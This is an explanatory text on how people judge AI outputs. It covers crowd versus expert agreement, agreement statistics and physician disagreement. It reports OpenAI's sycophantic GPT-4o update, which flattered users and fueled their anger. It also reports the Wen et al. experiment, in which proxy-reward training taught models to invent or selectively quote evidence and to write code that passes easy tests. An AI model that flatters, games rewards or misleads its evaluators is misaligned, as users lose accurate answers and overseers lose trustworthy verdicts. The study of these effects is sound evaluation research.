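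Researchers who study machine-written stories ran into similar trouble. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers that used raters hired on Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The vast majority left out crucial details of how the rating worked. In the paper's own experiments, crowd ratings improved when raters saw a human-written text next to the machine's, which gave them something to calibrate against. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites this work as a case where it took English teachers to tell human text from a model's. It also cites evidence that crowd raters tend to judge a text's form more than its content. This is a problem for a final check because an optimizer can usually improve form more easily than content.

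*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how three experts, a crowd and several language models rated emotional support in 200 conversations. In each conversation, one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. The raters answered 21 questions from four rating schemes, such as whether the helper gave advice that nobody had asked for. On a scale where 1 is again perfect agreement, the median across the questions was 0.58 among the experts, 0.60 between the experts and a language model, and only 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The crowd's ratings also tended to be high.

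Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be because people who don't write highly empathic messages don't recognize them either. When researchers ask people to write comforting messages, most write only moderately empathic ones by the standards of communication research. The explanation is plausible, but the experts' agreement has limits as evidence. Several questions ask whether a reply would make the other person feel understood, and only that person knows. The experts may also share a theory of good listening that some people in distress would find irritating.

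### Writers and general readers

Fiction is even harder to judge because it has no correct answers to check against. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs, the standard American graduate degree in creative writing. The writers imitated 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. For each author, the writers received twenty sample passages, a description of the style and an outline of what to write. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got the same material in a prompt. Newer models have since replaced all three.

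The researchers also *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further) for 30 of the authors, using everything each author had published except the passages that the writers and models were imitating.

Readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The same 28 writers served as expert readers and never judged their own work. Another 516 readers with college degrees came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. In each comparison, readers judged either which excerpt was better written or which was closer to the author's style. For the style comparisons, they also saw the author's original passage.

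Chakrabarty and colleagues report *odds ratios*, which are the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt divided by the odds that they chose the human one. A ratio above 1 favors AI. When readers must pick one of two excerpts, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing AI, so it makes the preference look stronger than the vote was. The table therefore also gives the approximate share of choices that went to AI.

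| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| MFA writers, style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

On quality, the writers clearly preferred the human excerpts to prompted AI text, while the general readers leaned toward the AI text. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, and the gap between them on quality shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12 but remained statistically significant.

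In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analyzed the same writers' judgments alongside those of 131 general readers, using the majority vote on each pair. Measured this way, the gap on quality fell from 38.7 points to 6.7 and was no longer significant. The result from 516 readers is probably the better guide, since a majority vote ignores how close each decision was. Either way, the experts' verdict moved much closer to the public's.

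The two groups also gave different reasons. General readers tended to praise excerpts that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. The writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images, and quoted lines to support their points.

Fine-tuning may have improved the text, or it may only have removed the signs by which writers recognize a machine. There is some evidence that it removed such signs. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted excerpts, writers were less likely to choose those that Pangram scored as more machine-like, and fine-tuning greatly weakened that link. Clichés accounted for about 16 percent of the link. But clichés are a fault in anyone's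 writing, so a writer who marks them down is judging the prose, and a model that stops producing them has improved.

The training method also suggests that the improvement was real. Fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce an author's own sentences and didn't use readers' approval, so the model had no direct way to learn what fools a reader. The writers' judgments also shifted most on style, which they could check against the author's real passage.

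The case is weaker for quality in general. A 450-word passage can't show whether a plot holds together, and the human competitors were imitating someone else's voice. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers afterwards, one worried about having looked "primarily for just readability" and having missed the more unusual excerpt. Several had lost confidence in their ability to tell good AI writing from human writing, but that is a different skill from judging quality, and failing at it doesn't make their preferences mistaken. Most likely, the fine-tuned excerpts were better imitations, but their lead in overall quality was smaller and less certain.

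### Where crowds do well

Crowds can come close to experts when a task breaks down into questions that any careful reader can answer. In *Small but Mighty*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) asked crowd raters to check rewrites that split a long sentence into shorter ones. The raters needed only the original sentence and the rewrite to answer six questions, such as whether the rewrite was grammatical and whether it dropped or added a fact. An expert from the research team then checked 64 rewrites. The expert approved more than about 80 percent of those that all three crowd raters had approved on every question, and fewer than about 10 percent of those that none of them had.

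Experts may also struggle on the items that divide a crowd. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, had 420 crowd raters compare pairs of answers to search queries. The raters' agreement score was only 0.19 at first. It rose to 0.41 when the researchers removed roughly the weakest quarter of the raters, and to 0.48 when they also excluded pairs whose answers differed too little to tell apart. Three of the researchers then judged 30 of the hardest pairs themselves, and their agreement was 0.03, hardly better than chance. The two answers in those pairs were probably about equally good, so paying for experts would have gained little.

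The rise from 0.19 is less impressive than it looks, because removing people who vote against the majority raises agreement almost automatically. The software identified weak raters from the pattern of votes alone, so, like latent class analysis, it can underrate a lone rater who notices a subtle mistake. Gienapp and colleagues also did not ask raters about factual correctness, because checking it would have meant comparing each answer closely with its sources. Their result supports using crowds to judge whether an answer is clear or thorough, but leaves open whether crowds can tell if it is true.

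Crowd workers did less well in a study by Nakamura and colleagues, which gave 165 of them the same instructions that the researchers and the language models had followed. The crowd workers struggled with the same ambiguous texts as the other raters, but agreed with the doctoral students less than recent language models did.

Crowd raters are the best judges when the text is meant for people like them. If the hospital also writes a version of each summary for patients, patients are the authority on whether they can follow it. A doctor who uses the word "anticoagulant" every day may not notice that it needs explaining. But patients can't tell whether the dose is right, so the hospital needs doctors too, and should ask each group only what it can answer. Similarly, a fiction publisher who wants to know what will sell should probably listen to the general readers, while the editor of a literary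 magazine should probably listen to the writers.

Experts from different fields sometimes look for different things. Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, asked three journalists, three climate scientists and two crowds to rate the credibility of 50 articles about climate and the environment. The average of about 15 ratings from either crowd had a correlation of 0.9 with the journalists' ratings but only 0.7 with the scientists'. The journalists stressed the publication's reputation, which readers can often judge from its name, while the scientists looked for accuracy and evidence. A developer could therefore truthfully report that the crowd matches experts or that it falls well short of them, depending on which experts did the rating.

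### When users and expert testers disagree

In April 2025, OpenAI had conflicting evidence from users and expert testers about an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update even though some of its expert testers, who spend a long time talking to each new model, had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off.

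The new model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, three days after completing the release, and later said that launching it was "the wrong call".

The users' approval was poor evidence, even though they were the intended audience and outnumbered the testers, because the update's training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward helped to weaken the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. The live test then measured the same sort of approval from the same sort of people. If users like flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in both training and the test.

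The testers did only slightly better. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy in this update, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it could not quantify any vague unease and weigh it against the favorable numbers.

OpenAI's own account covers a single launch and doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about models that later proved to be fine, so it isn't enough to show that the company should have listened to them. If the testers object to every update, their objection to this one meant little. To know how much weight their doubts deserved, OpenAI would have needed to record them before each release and check afterwards which ones came true.

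## Disagreement among experts

Three good doctors can read the same two summaries and disagree about which is better. The third premise allows for this, as long as their votes still produce a result when combined. Whether they do depends on how often the doctors disagree and, even more, on why they disagree.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is *percent agreement*, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can look impressive when there is little to disagree about. Suppose two doctors each approve or reject 100 summaries, most of which look fine:

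| | Second doctor approves | Second doctor rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor approves | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| First doctor rejects | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The doctors agree on 92 summaries. But two people who each approved 95 percent of the pile at random, without reading a word, would agree on 90.5 percent of it (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance,

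kappa = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The low figure reflects a real problem, because the doctors both rejected only one of the nine summaries that at least one of them rejected. If they had both approved 46, both rejected 46 and disagreed on the other 8, with each doctor rejecting 4, percent agreement would still be 92, but kappa would be 0.84.

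Kappa compares two raters, while *Krippendorff's alpha* works with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing, and can count some disagreements as worse than others. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians mark five language models' answers to the same 200 medical questions. One of the weaker models got only about 14 percent of its answers right. The physicians agreed on 89.1 percent of its answers, with a kappa of 0.618. For a stronger model, they agreed on 82.9 percent, but kappa was higher, at 0.656. The physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard, and agreed much less on these ratings, with alpha averaging 0.208 for difficulty and 0.598 for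 correctness. They had a reference answer on screen when judging correctness, but no comparable guide to difficulty.

A low coefficient can mislead too. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far language models had recognized a user's delusions. Alpha was 0.761 overall but negative for four models that never got past the first stage, even though the raters agreed most on those models. When almost all ratings are the same, the disagreement expected by chance is close to zero, so a few stray ratings can make alpha negative. Developers who publish a coefficient should therefore also publish the individual ratings.

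For numerical scores, researchers often report an *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. The ICC for one rater can differ widely from the ICC for the average of several. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), where experts rated simulated counseling sessions, the ICC on most scales was 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert and 0.79 to 0.84 for the averaged panel. The second range is only a rough guide because no session had the whole panel's ratings. Averaging raises reliability because errors that differ from rater to rater partly cancel. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so nine experts at 0.23 each would give about 0.73.

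Averaging experts' ratings can't make them reliable when there is nothing to measure. The simulated clients hardly resisted the counselor, so on the scale for handling resistance, the ICC was 0.03 for one expert and only 0.30 for the panel.

### What 71 percent agreement means

The best-known agreement figure for professional work comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, turned their real work into tasks. On 220 of these tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a professional's finished product with products by AI models, using the original request and its reference files. The products were unlabeled, but the blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

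Two experts who graded the same product agreed 71 percent of the time. An automated grader built on GPT-5 agreed with an expert 66 percent of the time.

A simple model shows what 71 percent could mean for the experts' accuracy. Suppose that one product in each pair really is better, that each expert picks it with probability q, and that their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

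a = q² + (1 − q)²

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2a − 1 = 4q² − 4q + 1 = (2q − 1)²

With a at 71 percent, (2q − 1)² is 0.42, so 2q − 1 is about 0.65 and q is about 82 percent.

The same model shows how disagreement weakens a result. If the hospital's new prompt really gives the better summary for a share c of letters, a single doctor will prefer it for a share

cq + (1 − c)(1 − q) = ½ + (2q − 1)(c − ½)

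A prompt that is better on 60 percent of letters therefore wins only about 56.5 percent of the votes. Disagreement has removed about a third of its lead, and the hospital would need about 2.4 times as many comparisons to detect the smaller lead. Having three doctors vote on every letter restores most of the lost lead, because the majority would be right about 92 percent of the time.

However, 82 percent is a generous estimate. GDPval allowed ties and counted a tie against a win as half an agreement. Under that rule, experts who chose at random among win, tie and loss would score 56 percent, compared with 50 percent in the two-choice model. Pairs also differ in difficulty. Suppose the better product is obvious in 42 percent of pairs, and experts guess at random on the rest. They would agree 71 percent of the time but also be right only 71 percent of the time. Adding experts wouldn't help,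 because a majority vote on the harder pairs would still be right only half the time. Shared mistakes also raise agreement without raising accuracy.

Because of the square in the formula, experts who are right 18 percent of the time would also agree 71 percent of the time. Such low accuracy is unlikely, but the example shows why agreement is evidence of reliability and never, by itself, of validity.

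### The agreement ceiling

Developers often treat the rate at which experts agree with each other as the upper limit for AI judges. By that standard, GDPval's automated grader looks nearly as good as an expert, since its rate of agreement with experts is only five percentage points lower.

The idea is partly right. Experts disagree, so no judge can match all of them, and a grader that agrees with an expert 66 percent of the time isn't necessarily wrong the other 34 percent. But a judge can exceed 71 percent agreement. In the model above, a judge that always picked the better product would agree with a single expert 82 percent of the time. If the automated grader's errors are independent of the experts', its 66 percent agreement implies an accuracy of about 75 percent, compared with 82 percent for the experts. The grader would then trail the experts by about 7 points in accuracy, compared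 with 5 points in agreement.

Agreement scores also depend on whether the comparison is with one expert or with a panel's consensus. In the study by Philipp and colleagues, two physicians agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.612, but a physician agreed with the majority of the other nine at 0.709. The consensus is easier to match because it is steadier than any one member. GPT-5.4 Mini, a small OpenAI model, agreed with the physicians' consensus at 0.616. The fair comparison is with 0.709, which puts the model lower, although the margins of error just overlap. A developer who used 0.612 instead could claim that the model performs like a physician. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came much closer to 0.709, at 0.694.

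An AI judge may agree with experts as often as they agree with each other on one set of texts, but less often on another. In GDPval, both kinds of agreement were highest for the weaker models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. The automated grader also agreed less with the experts about work by OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because models tend to favor their own answers. An engineer who checks the AI judge against doctors before optimizing the prompt should therefore check it again afterwards.

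### Why physicians split

The arithmetic so far assumes disagreement without explaining it. Judgments from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, help show where it comes from. Physicians judged whether an AI's response met a written criterion, with no partial credit. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion.

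The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. About 77 percent of the judgments were passes, so physicians voting at random in that proportion would have disagreed on about 35 percent. The chance-corrected agreement is therefore a little under 0.4, which is much weaker than the raw agreement rate of 77.5 percent suggests.

Some physicians are stricter than others, but this explains little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variance in the pass or fail labels, and dropping the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the rate of splits by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8 percent of the variance in the labels, mainly because some criteria are harder to meet than others, but it explained much less of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

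That leaves 81.8 percent unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas tested medical specialty, the wording of the criteria, the length of the response and several other features, but none explained much of it. They interpret the remainder as noise in how physicians judge particular cases. This overstates the noise, because their statistical model has no term for how good the response was. Part of the remainder must therefore come from responses that plainly met or plainly failed the criterion. The rate of splits suggests that roughly 70 percent of the remainder reflects physicians disagreeing about the same case.

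In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians judging the responses disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases when information was missing or the wording was unclear. They disagreed on 13.4 percent when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, almost the same as the 13.2 percent for conversations with no uncertainty.

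Surprisingly, genuine medical ambiguity makes no difference to disagreement. Perhaps physicians can agree that an unsettled question deserves a cautious answer, but each pictures a different patient when nobody mentions the patient's age or other drugs. The data are not enough to test that explanation. Missing context explains only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it would leave most disagreements unresolved. Still, the hospital can easily give its doctors the full discharge letter and tell them who will read the summary.

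The data have two gaps. About 94 percent of cases had exactly two graders, so most splits were one against one, with no majority to show which physician was unusual. And no physician judged the same case twice, so a firm difference of opinion looks the same as a physician who would have answered differently the next day. The second possibility is realistic, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists who reread breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53 percent of the time. The hospital could slip a few letters into the pile twice to see how often its doctors contradict themselves.

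### How the question changes the answer

In *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), three people with a background in tax law graded AI answers to German university exam questions, one legal point at a time, with partial credit allowed. Their intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure of agreement, was 0.367, and all three gave the same mark on only 3 of the 20 points. The sample is small, and much of the disagreement came from one grader who matched neither of the others.

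In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had three experts grade AI-made reports, spreadsheets and other documents for 50 professional tasks. Pairs of experts agreed on 99.8 percent of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.996. Nearly everything passed in the table of summaries, but here the experts marked about 30 percent of the criteria as failed, so chance alone would have given about 58 percent agreement.

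The two panels answered different kinds of question, so the German tax graders weren't necessarily worse at their job. The DeepMind experts gave a pass or fail on matters such as whether a calculated value fell within a stated tolerance or a required field was present. The tax graders had to decide how much credit a partly correct legal argument deserved, and experienced examiners could reasonably differ on that.

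The near-unanimity at DeepMind depended on decisions made before grading began. A professional wrote an average of 71 criteria per task and weighted each from 1 to 5, and a second expert reviewed the task. Other professionals might have chosen different criteria or weights, but the rubric's author had already decided for everyone else what makes a good report. The hospital could reach the same unanimity by asking whether a summary lists the new dose of the blood thinner. The answer would be important, but it wouldn't show whether doctors find the summary better than the old one.

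Experts can disagree even on yes-or-no criteria when the text is vague, because one may give credit for a point that is only implied while another requires it to be stated. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 82,500 decisions by one group of Chinese physicians with matching decisions by another. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to criteria met and criteria missed and equals 1 when the groups agree completely. Agreement ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which language model had written the answers. The cases with low agreement often involved answers that were plausible overall but left key points implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care or which drugs to avoid.

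Optimization could therefore change how much a panel agrees. It won't necessarily lower agreement, since GPT-5.2 had the highest benchmark score of the eleven models in the study and the second-highest agreement. But if an optimizer raises its score by making summaries smoother and more general, the doctors may start to disagree about what the text implies. The hospital should calculate agreement separately for the old and new summaries, because a combined figure would hide the change.

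### Comparing two texts or scoring one

How raters give their verdicts also affects how well those verdicts combine. Yang and colleagues had 51 lawyers judge legal work written at three intended levels of quality. Pairwise choices recovered the intended order far better than rubric scores did, and took a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7.

Individual choices were much less reliable than the pooled rank correlation of 0.91 suggests. A lawyer picked the version with the higher intended quality 66.9 percent of the time, and matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2 percent of the time. The correlation was high because it pooled about 17 choices for each pair of quality levels on each task. If 17 lawyers are each right 67 percent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 93 percent of the time. Panel members can therefore disagree often and still give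 a clear answer together, if their disagreement is mostly random.

The rubrics still performed poorly after pooling, although each version had about as many scores. The better and worse versions earned the same number of points in about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria. Removing the penalties for errors such as invented material made little difference. The rubrics may have covered the wrong things. They gave points for specific elements of structure, style and substance, while the three versions differed in qualities such as depth, clarity and judgment. Two memos can both mention the right clause and still differ in how well they analyze it. A rubric written to capture those differences might have done much better, so the result doesn't show that rubrics fail in general.

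The intended order may also be unreliable, because an "excellent" version is only what Claude Opus 4.6 wrote when told to be excellent on six qualities. These versions also tended to be longer, so the lawyers might have been rewarding length. To test this, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker version in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of the new comparisons. If being longer helps the better version as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66 percent of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better version was associated with length.

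This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, since a thorough analysis is often longer. But an optimizer can easily add length without adding analysis, and a panel making quick pairwise choices might reward the extra length. The hospital could limit both prompts to the same number of words, or at least check whether its doctors tend to pick the longer summary.

Rubrics are still useful for finding out what is wrong, so the hospital could ask its doctors which of two texts is more useful overall and use a short checklist for the facts.

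### When experts hold different standards

Correcting for chance, averaging scores and counting majorities all make the most sense if each text has one right verdict that raters sometimes miss. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty rejected that assumption in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), where they trace disagreement to ambiguous content, vague instructions and real differences between the people doing the labeling. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank similarly questioned whether such variation is a problem. On this view, reducing the votes to a single label discards information about which texts are ambiguous and how their readers differ.

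Some of the strongest evidence that experts disagree comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same rubric, which covered eight aspects of safety and quality. Their intraclass correlation coefficients, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. On one aspect, alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203, meaning they agreed less than they would by chance.

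The psychiatrists differed in consistent directions, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, so the negative alpha here can't be dismissed as a side effect of identical ratings. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where the stakes were highest, and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural background. If a reply urges someone to call a crisis line at once, the first might consider it responsible, while the second might think it likely to end the conversation. If the first rates it 5 and the second rates it 1, the average of 3 describes neither opinion.

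A sample of three psychiatrists with three approaches can't show whether these are common schools of thought or personal habits. People who explain their ratings in an interview may also describe a more orderly philosophy than the one they used. But carelessness would not produce consistent differences, so the main finding is credible. It also fits with the HealthBench result, where the identity of the physician barely mattered, because a physician's general outlook can affect a five-point rating of a broad quality much more than a verdict on a narrow yes-or-no criterion.

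Some consistent differences between experts don't affect a comparison. If a doctor scores everything a point lower than her colleagues do, she lowers the scores of the old and new summaries equally, and the difference cancels. But doctors who want different things from a summary disagree about which version is better, and adding more doctors won't resolve that. If 60 percent of the profession wants brevity and 40 percent wants detail, a larger panel will measure that split more precisely, while a small panel's result may depend on which doctors were available.

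The votes can help show which kind of disagreement a panel has. For example, two panels of three doctors might each prefer the new summary by two votes to one on all twenty letters, so that under majority rule it wins twenty out of twenty on both. If the dissenter on one panel changes from letter to letter, the disagreement looks like random error. If the same intensive care doctor on the other panel dissents every time, the new prompt has probably removed something that intensive care doctors need.

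A panel whose members apply different standards should therefore report each doctor's tally, specialty and reasons, as well as the winner. "Both general practitioners preferred the new summaries, and the intensive care doctor preferred the old ones because they kept the ventilator settings" is more useful than "the new summaries won 67 percent of the votes". For individual letters, the panel should keep the full split of votes, so that the engineer can tell a summary that everyone rejected from one that a minority liked. The hospital has to decide whose needs the summary should serve, or whether to write two versions, and it should do so before the vote if it can.

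Disagreement is worth preserving when experts hold different standards, but not when some of them have missed an error. If two doctors approve a summary with the wrong dose of a blood thinner and a third rejects it, the report should list the two approvals as mistakes.

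## An experiment in which training made wrong answers more convincing

Every panel sometimes approves a summary with the wrong dose. The fourth premise is that optimization hasn't made such mistakes more common. The best-known evidence against this premise is an experiment that Wen and colleagues presented in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They trained language models to raise a proxy score, then had people judge outputs from before and after the training. People approved a much larger share of the wrong outputs from the trained models, although the models had hardly improved at the tasks. Three other researchers later found serious faults in the training setup, which weaken some but not all of the paper's conclusions.

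### Truth, ratings and proxy

Wen and colleagues compare three measures: whether an output is correct (the *true reward*), the verdict of a person with limited time, and the proxy score, which is the only one used to train the model. If training raises the proxy score and the human verdicts but not correctness, the model has become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. They call this *unintended sophistry* because the developers did not mean to encourage it. Earlier researchers had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people.

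One of the two tasks was reading comprehension, with questions from QuALITY about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens (close to 4,000 words). Wen and colleagues reduced the four possible answers to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it, and the output counted as correct if the choice was right. The other task was programming, with problems from APPS that come with official unit tests.

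Both models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For reading, Wen and colleagues took Meta's Llama 2 and trained it to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier study. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder on about 2,100 reference solutions. These were the "before" models. Reinforcement learning then produced the "after" models, using three different proxies:

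- **Reading, general proxy.** A reward model learned from about 39,000 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to their own requests.
- **Reading, task-specific proxy.** A reward model learned from about 8,500 human judgments of answers and arguments like the ones in the experiment.
- **Programming.** No collection of human judgments was large enough, so Wen and colleagues wrote a rule that imitated how people check programs. In a pilot study, raters had typically written two or three simple tests, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests.

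The programming rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between two raters. The verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with whether the program really worked. Passing a couple of easy tests therefore predicted approval better than correctness did.

### The people who judged

Wen and colleagues hired 35 people for the reading task through Upwork, a website for freelancers. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programming task, they hired 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. They first screened both groups with a practice round, rejecting 10 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers, mainly for low accuracy, blind agreement with the model, carelessness or cheating.

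The readers had three minutes per question, with the passage available. At 250 words a minute, a typical passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so they had to search for the relevant lines. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Neither group knew which model had produced an output, and no one judged the same question twice.

Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $4 for a correct one with moderate confidence, $2 for "unsure" or for a moderately confident mistake, and $1 for a fully confident mistake. This made it profitable to sound certain, since a programmer with an even chance of being right could expect $5 for claiming full confidence, $3 for moderate confidence and $2 for "unsure". Wen and colleagues therefore warn against reading the confidence ratings as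 probabilities. But the scheme gave nobody a reason to be lenient, because a confident rejection paid as well as a confident approval.

These raters were screened more thoroughly than many crowd raters and had better reasons to be careful. But unlike the members of a good expert panel, each worked alone and under time pressure.

### What training changed

Wen and colleagues judged the effect of training on 250 questions for each setup. Approval rose in all three setups, while correctness barely rose.

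| Setup | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general proxy | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific proxy | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained on the task-specific proxy, the readers were wrong 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Their approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points, but their overall approval rose by only 6.0 points, so they probably approved fewer right answers than before.

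The spectrum effect, a change in the mix of errors, could also raise the false positive rate. Wen and colleagues partly ruled it out by calculating the rate only on questions that both models got wrong. Each question in the reading task had two possible answers, so both models must have chosen the same wrong one, and the rise in the rate must come from differences in their arguments. The programming result is less clear, because two programs can fail for different reasons, and some of the rise may come from a shift toward bugs that are harder to spot.

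The false positive rates are based on about 100 questions per setup, the part of each sample that both models got wrong. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but increases of 18 to 24 points are larger than chance would usually produce.

The evidence suggests that the raters did not try less hard on the trained models' outputs. Readers used their full three minutes for both models. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Nor do a few gullible raters explain the result. Between 71 and 76 percent of the readers, depending on the proxy, and 90 percent of the programmers made more mistakes on the trained models' outputs. The average increase was statistically significant in every setup, though only barely for the programmers (p = 0.049).

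Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, giving credit only for correct answers or for programs that passed every official test. Raters judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the proxies. So how much reinforcement learning makes wrong answers more convincing depends heavily on the reward used.

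The comparison is limited on the reading task because the true reward gave no credit for a good argument. Training therefore didn't push the model to improve its arguments, and raters often found them unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. Getting both a correct answer and a clear explanation would require a score that also covers the explanation, and that score could again make wrong answers more convincing.

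### How the outputs misled people

On the reading task, the untrained model's errors were often easy to spot. It might begin by defending answer A and end by defending answer B, or offer a quotation unrelated to its choice. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their reasoning errors were subtler. Both models invented evidence, but raters found the trained model's inventions more convincing.

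Some of the misleading evidence consisted of real quotations from the story. One question asked whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in a science fiction story, are robots or aliens. The answer is robots, but both models chose aliens and quoted the story to support that answer. A rater noticed that the untrained model's quotation didn't rule out robots. The trained model picked passages about the Belphins' distant origins, and a rater accepted them as "the evidence needed". Checking that the quotations appear in the story would not have exposed this mistake, because the problem was what they left out.

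On the programming task, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, while wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3 percent, but the rater recognized only the untrained model's program as wrong. The trained model had learned to pass easy tests because the proxy rewarded it for doing so, and the raters' tests were also easy.

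The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had more tangled logic and fewer *helper functions*, the small named pieces that divide a program into steps. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, which these programs were good at passing. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Avoiding those mistakes is an improvement, but it removes a warning sign when the rest of the program is still wrong.

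Software did no better than people at catching these programs. Wen and colleagues tried a *probe*, a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behavior. It did little better than guessing on these programs, though probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a trigger.

### Where the right answers came from

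The readers who settled the answer key for the reading task spent about 50 to 60 minutes on each passage and its 20 questions. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to compose the questions. The majority answer, counting the writer's own, became the official one. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most readers called ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620.

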